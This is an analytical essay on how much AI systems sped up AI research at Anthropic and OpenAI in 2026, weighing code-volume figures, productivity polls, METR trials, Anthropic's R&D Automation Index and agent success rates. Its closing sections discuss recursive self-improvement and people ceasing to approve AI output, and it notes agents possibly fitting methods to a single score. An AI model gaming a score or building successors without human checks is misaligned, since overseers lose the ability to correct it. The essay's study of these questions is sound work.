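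Anthropic's article uses inconsistent baselines. Its body compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, while its introduction compares today's output with 2021–2025. Kwa uses 2021–2024, which is equivalent to using 2024 because output per engineer stayed constant until the end of that year. Output then rose, and by Kwa's figures it reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025. If it rose evenly through that year, the average for 2021–2025 would be about a fifth above the 2024 level, and output in the second quarter of 2026 would be 6.7 times that average, compared with eight times the 2024 level. The introduction is probably a loose summary, and the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

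The growth since then is harder to take at face value. Output per engineer was 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second, and Anthropic's prospectus puts it at more than 45 times in the third. It's hard to believe that engineers got over five times as much done in the summer as in the spring, so by the third quarter, if not earlier, lines of code had stopped tracking useful work closely. METR (2026) had already cautioned about the eightfold figure in July, noting that code production is difficult to map to productivity in research and development.

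### The lines not credited to Claude

If each engineer's code output rose eightfold from 2024 and Claude's share was at least 80%, the code not credited to Claude was up to 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times an engineer's entire 2024 output. The code from other sources exceeded the 2024 total unless Claude's share was at least 87.5%.

That is odd for a company where people say they have given up typing code. Anthropic quotes one employee who had not written any code for about five months.

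If the remainder splits as it did in the hypothetical company described earlier, people type half of it, ordinary programs generate 30%, and Claude writes the 20% that the attribution system misses. Each engineer would then be typing 0.8 times as much code as an engineer merged in 2024. Some of the 2024 code was presumably machine-generated too, so the amount of typing would hardly have fallen.

If people now type only a tenth as much as they did, their lines would be a little over 1% of the total, and generated files and missed lines would have to make up nearly 19%. This is possible, because agents add libraries and reorganise projects, which causes ordinary programs to rewrite long files. The number of generated lines could therefore grow along with Claude's own. But Claude would then have written about 98% or more of the lines written by either people or Claude, and the official 80% would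 seriously understate its share.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases, though Kwa thinks people now write very little code by hand, which favors the second. If people still type as much code as they did in 2024, agents haven't freed any of the hours they spent typing, and the company's whole gain comes from the additional work Claude does. If they have nearly stopped, they also have those hours for other work.

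### How much of the job is coding

Amdahl's law, which Anthropic invoked to explain why human review had become a bottleneck, also gives the most that engineers can gain from faster coding:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of working time that a task used to take, *s* is how many times faster the task has become, and *S* is the resulting overall speedup. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the time writing code, or 16 hours of a 40-hour week. If writing code took no time, the same work would take 24 hours, and *S* would be 1/0.6, or 1.67. The work would go four times as fast only if writing code had taken 75% of the time.

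| Share of time once spent coding | Coding is twice as fast | Coding is eight times as fast | Coding is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 2.91 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 4.71 | 10.00 |

A tenfold gain appears only in the bottom right corner, where coding once took 90% of the time and now takes none. Anyone who infers a tenfold speedup from AI writing 90% of the code is therefore confusing the share of lines with the share of hours. Few engineers spend 90% of their week writing code, since they also attend meetings, work on designs, do reviews and deal with failures.

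The calculation leaves out how agents change the rest of the job. Some of that work takes longer. If coding took no time for the engineer with the 40-hour week but checking the agent's work added four hours, the old week's work would take 28 hours and the gain would fall from 1.67 to 1.43.

Agents also speed up parts of the job other than writing code. Claude took about two hours to trace the crashing training jobs to a debugging option, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. Most of that work was investigation, and the fix may have been a single line. The percentage of lines written by AI barely reflects gains like this, so it can understate the effect on speed as well as overstate it.

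### Code that would not otherwise exist

Amdahl's law also assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster. In practice, people ask for more code when it becomes easier to produce, and some of what they ask for has little value. Writing for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt gave this as his reason for expecting less than a twofold gain from 90% AI-written code. He added that the gain would be especially low if employees were using AI as much as possible to learn how to use it or to test their own company's product. Both motives are plausible at Anthropic.

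Kwa gives examples of barely useful code from METR, where he works. People there have had agents do work that nobody would have done by hand, such as drawing a diagram of how every task in a project depends on the others and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check.

Evidence from outside AI developers is similar. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) discusses a study in which AI use raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a much smaller effect on the number of software releases on GitHub. The effect on products and features that people use may be smaller still, since a release isn't the end of the process.

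But code that wouldn't otherwise exist can be valuable. The 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026 are Anthropic's best example. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic counts the fixes among the work that wouldn't have happened without Claude.

However, it would be wrong to credit Claude with four years of engineering. Anthropic could have assigned someone to the problem at any time and evidently chose not to spend four years on it, so the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's ordinary work. They were presumably worth more than the time the engineer spent on them, which was at most about a month if the whole job fitted into April. Their value could be anywhere between the two, a range of nearly fifty to one, and counting the lines in the fixes wouldn't narrow it.

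Kwa uses the same reasoning to set a minimum value for barely useful code. He thinks most people get less than a 25-fold speed-up on such tasks. If they still choose to do them, work that would take an hour by hand must be worth at least 4% of an hour of core coding. That minimum is low, but if people choose their tasks sensibly, the extra code has some value.

### From eight times the code to a researcher's output

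Kwa goes further and tries to work out what eight times the code implies about a researcher's total output. He borrows a production function from economics, which is a formula for how much a worker or firm produces from several inputs. The inputs here are code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version, called Cobb-Douglas, the increase in total output is

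U = M^β

where *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, and no help from AI on anything but code, *U* is the square root of eight, or 2.83.

This is more than the maximum of 2 that Amdahl's law gives for someone who spends half the time coding, because Kwa allows extra code to replace other work. A researcher who can't decide between two designs might once have argued about them for a week, but can now have an agent build both. If code couldn't replace other work, a researcher would have no good reason to produce more than twice as much of it, because spending every hour on the non-coding half of the job would only double that half. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so either code does replace some other work or they merged a lot of code they didn't need.

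Kwa doesn't know how easily code replaces other work, so he tries a wide range of assumptions with a more general formula. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91. If code is a poor substitute for other work, coding must have become about 23 times as fast to produce an eightfold rise, which leaves researchers much more time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, coding needs to have become only about five times as fast, because researchers now spend most of their time on it. The total gain is nearly the same in both cases, but only when the rise in code is close to *e*², or about 7.4.

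He then relaxes the assumption that all code is alike. If AI speeds up routine code much more than high-stakes code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 to correct for wordy code lowers the gain further, to between 1.8 and 2.1. But if AI makes the non-coding half of the job even 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

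His colleague Nate Rush thinks this relies too heavily on one number. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and around half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's simple formula would then give a gain of about 1.6.

The third quarter also counts against Kwa's method. By the same formula, a 45-fold rise in code would imply that researchers were producing 6.7 times as much as before AI. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the average line of code had become less valuable. Kwa warns that his assumption that people allocate their time sensibly probably becomes less accurate as AI gets faster. People may enjoy having agents build things, and doing so keeps getting easier. His estimate for the second quarter is reasonable, but it isn't safe to extend it to later quarters.

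### What employees report and what experiments find

Another approach is to ask the people doing the work. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That last condition should exclude most unneeded work, such as unnecessary dashboards and diagrams.

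By Amdahl's law, even if coding no longer took any time, that could explain a fourfold gain only for people who used to spend at least three-quarters of their time on it. Either Claude was also speeding up a lot of other work or the respondents were overestimating the gain, and probably both. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

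METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report, for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It considered the results little evidence about the level of overall risk. Sample size is less of a problem in a poll of 130 people, but respondents can still only estimate what they would have produced without AI.

METR's best-known evidence on such estimates is its early-2025 trial, which randomly assigned the tasks on which open-source developers could use AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

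The developers thought they were working at 1.2 times their usual speed but were working at about 0.84 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.4. The same error at Anthropic would reduce the poll's fourfold gain to 2.8-fold. There is no particular reason to expect the same error, though, because the developers were using much weaker models and part of their mistake came from inexperience with AI, which can hardly apply to people who use Claude all day.

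METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed over 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. That 18% means they worked about 1.2 times as fast. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

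But the trial was failing because many developers were avoiding work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they were leaving out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If that estimate was roughly right, the trial was missing the tasks on which AI helped most. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Other developers declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

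The time measurements had also become unreliable, because developers worked on other things while an agent ran. METR concluded that its figures probably understated the benefit and were only very weak evidence of its size. It still thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The early-2025 slowdown therefore shouldn't be cited as a fact about current agents. It is better evidence that people can misjudge their own speed, even on work they have just finished.

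By November 2026 METR was testing a design in which participants couldn't avoid the tasks that suited AI best. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had the same task, which was to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

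Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, which avoids the recruitment problem but means that the 1.8 isn't a gain over unaided work. If working with Opus 4.6 was faster than working without AI on this task, Fable 5's total advantage was larger. However, the task had a clear score and involved repeated measurement and adjustment, which agents do well, so the result can't be applied to a researcher's whole week.

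### Four times the output, less than twice the progress

According to Benzinga, Anthropic judged in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. That seems to contradict its poll from five months earlier, in which the median researcher reported a fourfold gain with weaker models.

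In the poll, individuals reported how much more they produced, while the Risk Report's figure is about how fast the company as a whole improves its models. That speed also depends on how much computing power the company has for experiments, which would stay the same if everyone at Anthropic became four times as productive overnight.

Kwa cites a rough conversion suggested by Greenblatt, in which the speed of AI R&D grows in proportion to the speed-up in people's work raised to the power 0.55. A fourfold speed-up in people's work would then make progress about 2.1 times as fast, and a threefold speed-up about 1.8 times. If the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than four, as Anthropic expected, the poll and the Risk Report are consistent. The exponent is only an estimate, but almost any plausible value would make the company's gain much smaller than the individual's.

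Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a warning threshold. The technology news site SiliconANGLE quotes the Risk Report's version as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic judged that it hadn't reached this point, but with much less confidence than in April, when it described the acceleration as "well short" of a doubling in the document it published with Mythos Preview.

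The public wording in August was also firmer than the private wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential version of the Risk Report that METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

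The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful. Readers of the public version learned that progress was less than twice as fast, but "about twice" would have described the evidence better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic was stating in its prospectus by early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

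That investigation produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the contributions are additive, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its previous level.

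The attribution to AI is open to dispute. On the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun training its models to reason at length. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic might have been getting the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. METR's view is partly compatible with this, since METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played the larger role in late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about what has kept the pace high since then.

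Even if METR is right about all of this, progress was about twice as fast as before, while lines of code per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level. The growth in lines of code would have been almost no help in estimating how much progress had sped up.

### Lines changed at OpenAI

OpenAI's November 2026 account of research acceleration includes a chart of lines of code changed, which Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads as a rise of about eight times per contributor. The match with Anthropic's eightfold figure is probably a coincidence, because lines changed can include deleted or edited lines, while Anthropic counts merged lines against a 2024 baseline.

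In September, OpenAI cautioned that it can easily count the code its teams generate but can't be sure what those counts mean for the progress of its research. It expected overall progress to grow more slowly than such measures. As agents take over some tasks, the ones they do worst will take up more of researchers' time, which is another example of Amdahl's law.

The number of experiments is closer to what a researcher is trying to produce. In September OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, but noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal. By November, in Grendel1209's reading of the charts, the number had almost levelled out while the use of agents kept rising rapidly. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic, arguing that OpenAI's models are nearly as good, so if agents had doubled the pace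 of research at Anthropic, OpenAI should be showing a large gain too.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a shortage of chips can hold down the number of experiments no matter how productive the researchers are. The researchers may also be running larger experiments, or choosing them better. But the charts make it hard to treat the amount of code as a measure of research output. If OpenAI's researchers change eight times as many lines while running only slightly more experiments, they are changing several times as many lines per experiment. Some of the extra code could be better tools and more careful checks, and some could just be longer programs.

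## What the figures show about the automation of AI research

Writing code and running experiments are only part of the work of developing a new model. Someone also has to choose the questions, design the experiments, interpret the results and decide which findings to use in the next training run. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, it could be doing most of the company's research or little of it, depending on who does the other work.

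In interviews from 2024, published as Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, every participant expected automation over the next five years to focus on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Coding does seem to have come first, but only two years into that period, AI developers are already publishing figures on the other work too.

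### Six phases of work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, wanted a more direct measure of research automation than the usual proxies. Forecasters often extrapolate computing power or the length of the software tasks that models can complete, but neither covers work such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. Economists who study automation in other jobs often start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks, but these tasks are too broad to be of much use here. For example, one task listed for computer scientists is to find solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes nearly everything an AI engineer does.

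Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes more than sixty narrower tasks, in six phases:

| Phase | What the work includes | Some evidence about AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Planning makes up very little of what OpenAI's agents write |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Agents designed every experiment in one safety project |
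| Build | Code and datasets | Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code |
| Run | Training runs, evaluations, hardware, serving users | OpenAI's agents usually succeed at monitoring training runs |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside research | Claude sometimes suggests better next steps than researchers took |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | OpenAI's researchers ask colleagues for technical help less often |

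The AI share of merged code mostly measures the build phase. Running and analysing experiments also takes code, but much of it is one-off code that nobody merges.

Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. For an engineer who has to keep a training run healthy overnight, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Name | What happens during the night |
|---|---|---|
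| 0 | Not used | The engineer does everything |
| 1 | Marginal | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2 | Assists | AI draws charts of the run, and the engineer reads all of them |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI traces a fault the engineer has noticed, and the engineer chooses the repair |
| 4 | Leads | AI watches the run and prepares repairs, and the engineer approves them |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI keeps the run healthy with little or no human involvement |

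Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It split a task in two whenever AI might plausibly automate the parts at very different times, and it divided work that requires research "taste" especially finely because people disagree about it. These choices affect any percentage calculated from the list. For example, choosing experiments could count ten times instead of once if the list splits it into ten tasks.

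### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied Epoch AI's levels to its own work. The resulting R&D Automation Index is one of the measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. An article on a Chinese technology news site, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the procedure:

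1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It arranged them in a tree with 542 nodes, of which 378 are the most specific categories.
3. Claude investigated how people at the company carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude judge assigned the automation levels.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D, up from under 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work and did none of the measured work autonomously. So Claude was at level 3 for between about 64% and 74% of the work, doing large chunks while a person made the decisions and put the pieces together.

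The share of work that Claude leads depends on how one weights different tasks. Suppose that each month a team restarts failed jobs 900 times, at ten minutes each, and holds ten 20-hour discussions about research direction. If Claude leads only the restarts, it leads one of two categories (50%), 900 of 910 tasks (99%) and 150 of 350 hours (43%). If tasks are weighted by their effect on the next model, its share might be close to zero. So the 26% doesn't necessarily mean that Claude has replaced a quarter of researchers' hours, or that it contributes a quarter of what makes the next model better.

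The sample could also favour Claude, because an agent leaves a detailed log of everything it does, while a researcher can drop a bad idea without leaving a record. Sampling from documents probably misses some of the most human parts of the job.

The judge's errors matter most at the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads", because most of the work is just below it. If 92% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and the judge wrongly rated a tenth of the collaborative work as "leads", the true figure for August would be about 19% instead of 26%. But an error of that size is unlikely to explain the whole rise since February.

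The worry behind the index, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, is that AI will go from collaborating to leading and start to make consequential decisions, such as where to take AI research. But Claude can also lead on a task with no such decisions, like upgrading a library across thousands of files. So a rise in the index is more worrying if it comes from the decide phase than from maintenance.

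In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that this research would plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year.

The February and August figures fit very different curves. If Claude led 1% in February and 26% in August, a straight line reaches 51% in February 2027, while a logistic curve, the usual S-shape for the spread of a technology, reaches 92%. Todd's date for "leads" is reasonable on either projection. His date for near full automation is less well supported, because the measured share of autonomous work is still zero, so there is no trend to extend. Moving a task from level 4 to level 5 also means that people stop approving the output, which a company could refuse to allow however good the model was.

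### Why Claude can write most of the code but lead a quarter of the work

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, and in August it led 26% of the company's AI R&D. Part of the gap exists because some AI R&D involves no merged code. But the two figures would differ even if AI R&D consisted entirely of programming.

Suppose a researcher wants to test a new way of filtering training data. She tells Claude which filter to try and how to measure the effect, and Claude writes 500 lines of code. She notices that the filter is also removing good data, tells Claude to use a different rule, and decides from the results that the idea isn't worth pursuing. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude collaborated on this research rather than led it, even though it wrote all the code.

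In January, an Anthropic spokesperson put Claude's share of the company's code at 70% to 90%, and in February Claude led less than 1% of the company's R&D work. By late summer, its share of the code had passed 90%, a rise of at most 30 percentage points, and it led a quarter of the R&D work. Someone tracking only the share of code would have missed most of this change in the division of labour, because that share was already high before the change began.

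Claude can also lead a task while adding little or no code to the codebase. For example, an agent might watch a training run overnight, restart two machines and report in the morning.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it said it had succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision.

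Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI was judging by its own metrics. The definition is also fairly easy to meet, because a system that "can" do tasks lasting several days might do so only occasionally. "Under human direction" also allows a person to choose the task and correct the work along the way. An intern of this kind could be at level 3 or level 4 on Epoch AI's scale.

According to OpenAI's figures, its agents ran for fewer total hours before June 2026 than the people in its research organisation worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

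The 3.1 figure is better evidence of how widely OpenAI's researchers delegate to agents than of how much the agents accomplish. Agents could supply 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays without doing 76% of the research, because OpenAI counts the time they run, including any time they spend on failed attempts. An agent could spend an hour waiting for a test to finish, or do in an hour what would take a person all day. Use is also uneven. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, so a minority of heavy users probably accounts for much of the agent time.

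The kinds of work the agents do are more informative. OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens by Epoch AI's phases and found that research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small part of the total. A decision can be very short, but if researchers were asking agents to evaluate whole research programmes, the agents would presumably write long analyses, and planning would make up more of the total.

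As a side effect of the growth in technical help, one of the main channels where OpenAI's researchers ask other teams for support has become quieter. The company doesn't believe the questions have moved to another channel run by people. Several teams have also had fewer visitors at their troubleshooting office hours, and one has stopped holding them. This evidence is indirect, but it comes from what researchers did for their own reasons, so it doesn't depend on a model's grading.

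### How often OpenAI's agents succeed alone

OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish a research task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the figures from the company's November update:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

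These are large improvements in seven months, but the agents still failed or needed help on 54% of the shorter tasks. The success rates also seem low for a company that had already announced its research intern, whose definition includes work lasting several days. The low rates are compatible with that announcement because the intern may receive direction, while the rates cover only work done without help.

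Research usually needs many tasks to go right. Suppose an improvement requires ten tasks of two to four hours, and an agent has a 46% chance of completing each. It would complete all ten on the first try only about once in 2,400 attempts. If it could recognise each failure and try each task up to five times, and if the attempts were independent, it would complete all ten about 62% of the time. Real attempts won't be independent, because a model that misunderstands a task once may misunderstand it every time. But the example illustrates why recognising failures, which is a large part of what people now contribute, can be worth more than a modest increase in skill.

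Success varies greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. One likely reason is that a training run produces a stream of measurements in which problems are often visible, while serving code has to be fast and reliable inside a large existing system.

This variation makes the overall improvement harder to interpret. Suppose researchers gave agents only these two types of task. The agents would succeed 36% of the time if a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and 52% of the time if half were, even with no improvement in the model. OpenAI's researchers did use agents more for monitoring as the year went on, so some of the increase could have come from the change in the mix of tasks. That change probably doesn't explain all of the increase, since researchers were also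 giving agents more complex work.

The spread also makes it harder to infer research automation from the share of code that AI writes. Serving code counts toward the share of merged lines, but OpenAI's agents fail three times out of four when they write it without help. Engineers could still have agents write nearly all of that code and correct it until it works, which would bring the AI share close to 100%.

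### Experiments with a fixed goal

Whether AI could do research alone depends heavily on judgment. Anthropic has tested its models on several parts of research, and they do best when someone else has set the goal.

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

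Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that nobody should expect real training to become 52 times as fast. Comparisons between models and with the human are more meaningful. They show that Claude is far better than a skilled person at a small experimental loop, at least within a working day. But someone had already decided which number was worth improving, and the loop included a check for mistakes.

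Another project left more of the research to the agents. In work that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents tackled an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. If people someday have to supervise models more capable than themselves, they may face a similar difficulty. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found. Anthropic scored the results like this:

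share of gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. Two researchers working a 40-hour week would have put in 80 hours, so the agents had ten times as long. The researchers might have recovered much more than 23% with ten weeks each. But the agents cost about $22.50 an hour, so a company could easily afford to give them the extra time.

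The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents may have found methods suited to the particular test, which is a common danger when a search has a single score to improve. A good researcher would want to know early whether a method was likely to work elsewhere, and judging that is a different skill from raising the score.

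### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's most direct test of research judgment used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a moment where the researcher took a detour that didn't help. Models received only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

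Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With so few moments, chance could move either percentage by eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The test favours the model because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly. When people had chosen well, in the 127 cases that Anthropic used to check its judge for bias, the models won only about 20% of the time. How often would researchers have to choose badly for the model to be the better guide overall? If every decision resembled one set or the other, and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview, the break-even point would be

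(50% − 20%) ÷ (64% − 20%) ≈ 68%

The model would give better advice on average only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were of the bad kind. That seems unlikely for experienced researchers, so people probably still had better judgment overall as of April.

In both sets, the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had carried out the model's suggestion. Knowing the outcome makes an alternative look better if the researcher's choice failed and worse if it succeeded. The true rates could therefore be closer together than 64% and 20%. Running the suggested steps would settle this, though it would take far more resources than asking a judge.

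METR (2026) found similar weaknesses when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some hard software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. In a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

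AI can both choose and run experiments. The agents in Anthropic's safety project designed all of theirs and recovered far more of the gap than the two researchers did. But people chose the problem and how to score it, so the project doesn't show that a model could decide what a company should study next year.

### Is most progress perspiration?

In June, Anthropic responded to the objection that people still do the part that matters most. It argued that AI rarely advances through sudden insights, and that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, find out what breaks, fix it and try again, which Anthropic said Claude is good at. It cited Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and said AI is increasingly automating the perspiration.

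The company expects progress to keep compounding even if Claude never develops good research taste, because people can spend their time on the small fraction of work that sets direction while Claude does the rest. Each person would then direct far more work than before.

The history in this argument is plausible, but incremental progress also takes judgment. Suppose a company has 1,000 ideas for small improvements and enough chips to test 100 of them properly each month. If 5% of the ideas are good, choosing at random yields five improvements a month, while a researcher whose choices are right 20% of the time gets 20. Agents that can write the code for all 1,000 ideas don't change either number, and only leave more ideas waiting for chips. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

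On this view, people's choices and the supply of computing power limit how fast research can go, so automating the rest soon stops helping. Amdahl's law, which the last section applied to coding time, implies the same for research as a whole. OpenAI also says that computing power may matter more as other limits ease.

But agents could ease both limits. If they make experimental code more efficient, the same chips can test more ideas. If a model's choices were right 30% of the time, compared with the researcher's 20%, the same 100 tests would yield 30 improvements a month instead of 20. The objection is weaker now that agents can design experiments as well as write code, at least when people have chosen the problem.

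Estimates differ on how much computing power limits progress. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to speed up people's work by roughly ten times as much as the company had observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that ten times a fourfold gain, or about a 40-fold speedup of everyone's work, would do much more than double progress. The post guesses that a speedup of about fivefold would be enough.

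The disagreement is about the exponent that converts people's speed into overall progress, which the last section put at roughly 0.55. If doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold speedup in people's work, the exponent is about 0.19, and if it takes a fivefold speedup, the exponent is about 0.43. A fourfold speedup would then make progress 1.3 times as fast in the first case and 1.8 times as fast in the second.

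METR tentatively estimates that AI raised the pace of progress in October to roughly 1.8 times the earlier pace. If the fivefold estimate is right, AI would have had to make people's work about 3.9 times as fast to do this, close to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's median researcher reported in March. If the 40-fold estimate is right, AI would have had to make their work about 23 times as fast, which is hard to believe. If METR's attribution is even approximately right, the shortage of computing power held back progress much less than Anthropic had thought.

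Lorica notes that much of that evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. In METR's judgment, no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a bottleneck might not become obvious until the company reaches it. Mowshowitz, who thinks the situation is grim, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

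On balance, Anthropic's view of incremental progress fits the 2026 evidence better than the view that human judgment and chips determine the pace. People's remaining choices still matter, because when agents can pursue a direction quickly, a good choice is worth more and a bad one wastes more computing power.

### How far this is from recursive self-improvement

If AI eventually took over the choices as well, AI systems would be building their own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic writes that this isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Progress would then depend on how much computing power AI systems had and how fast they found more efficient methods, while people mostly oversaw and checked the work.

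By the index, Anthropic was still well short of this in August, because Claude did nothing autonomously and people directed about three-quarters of the work more closely than level 4 requires. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But the pace of progress doesn't show how much of the work is automated. A company can move twice as fast with people involved in every task, as Anthropic apparently was.

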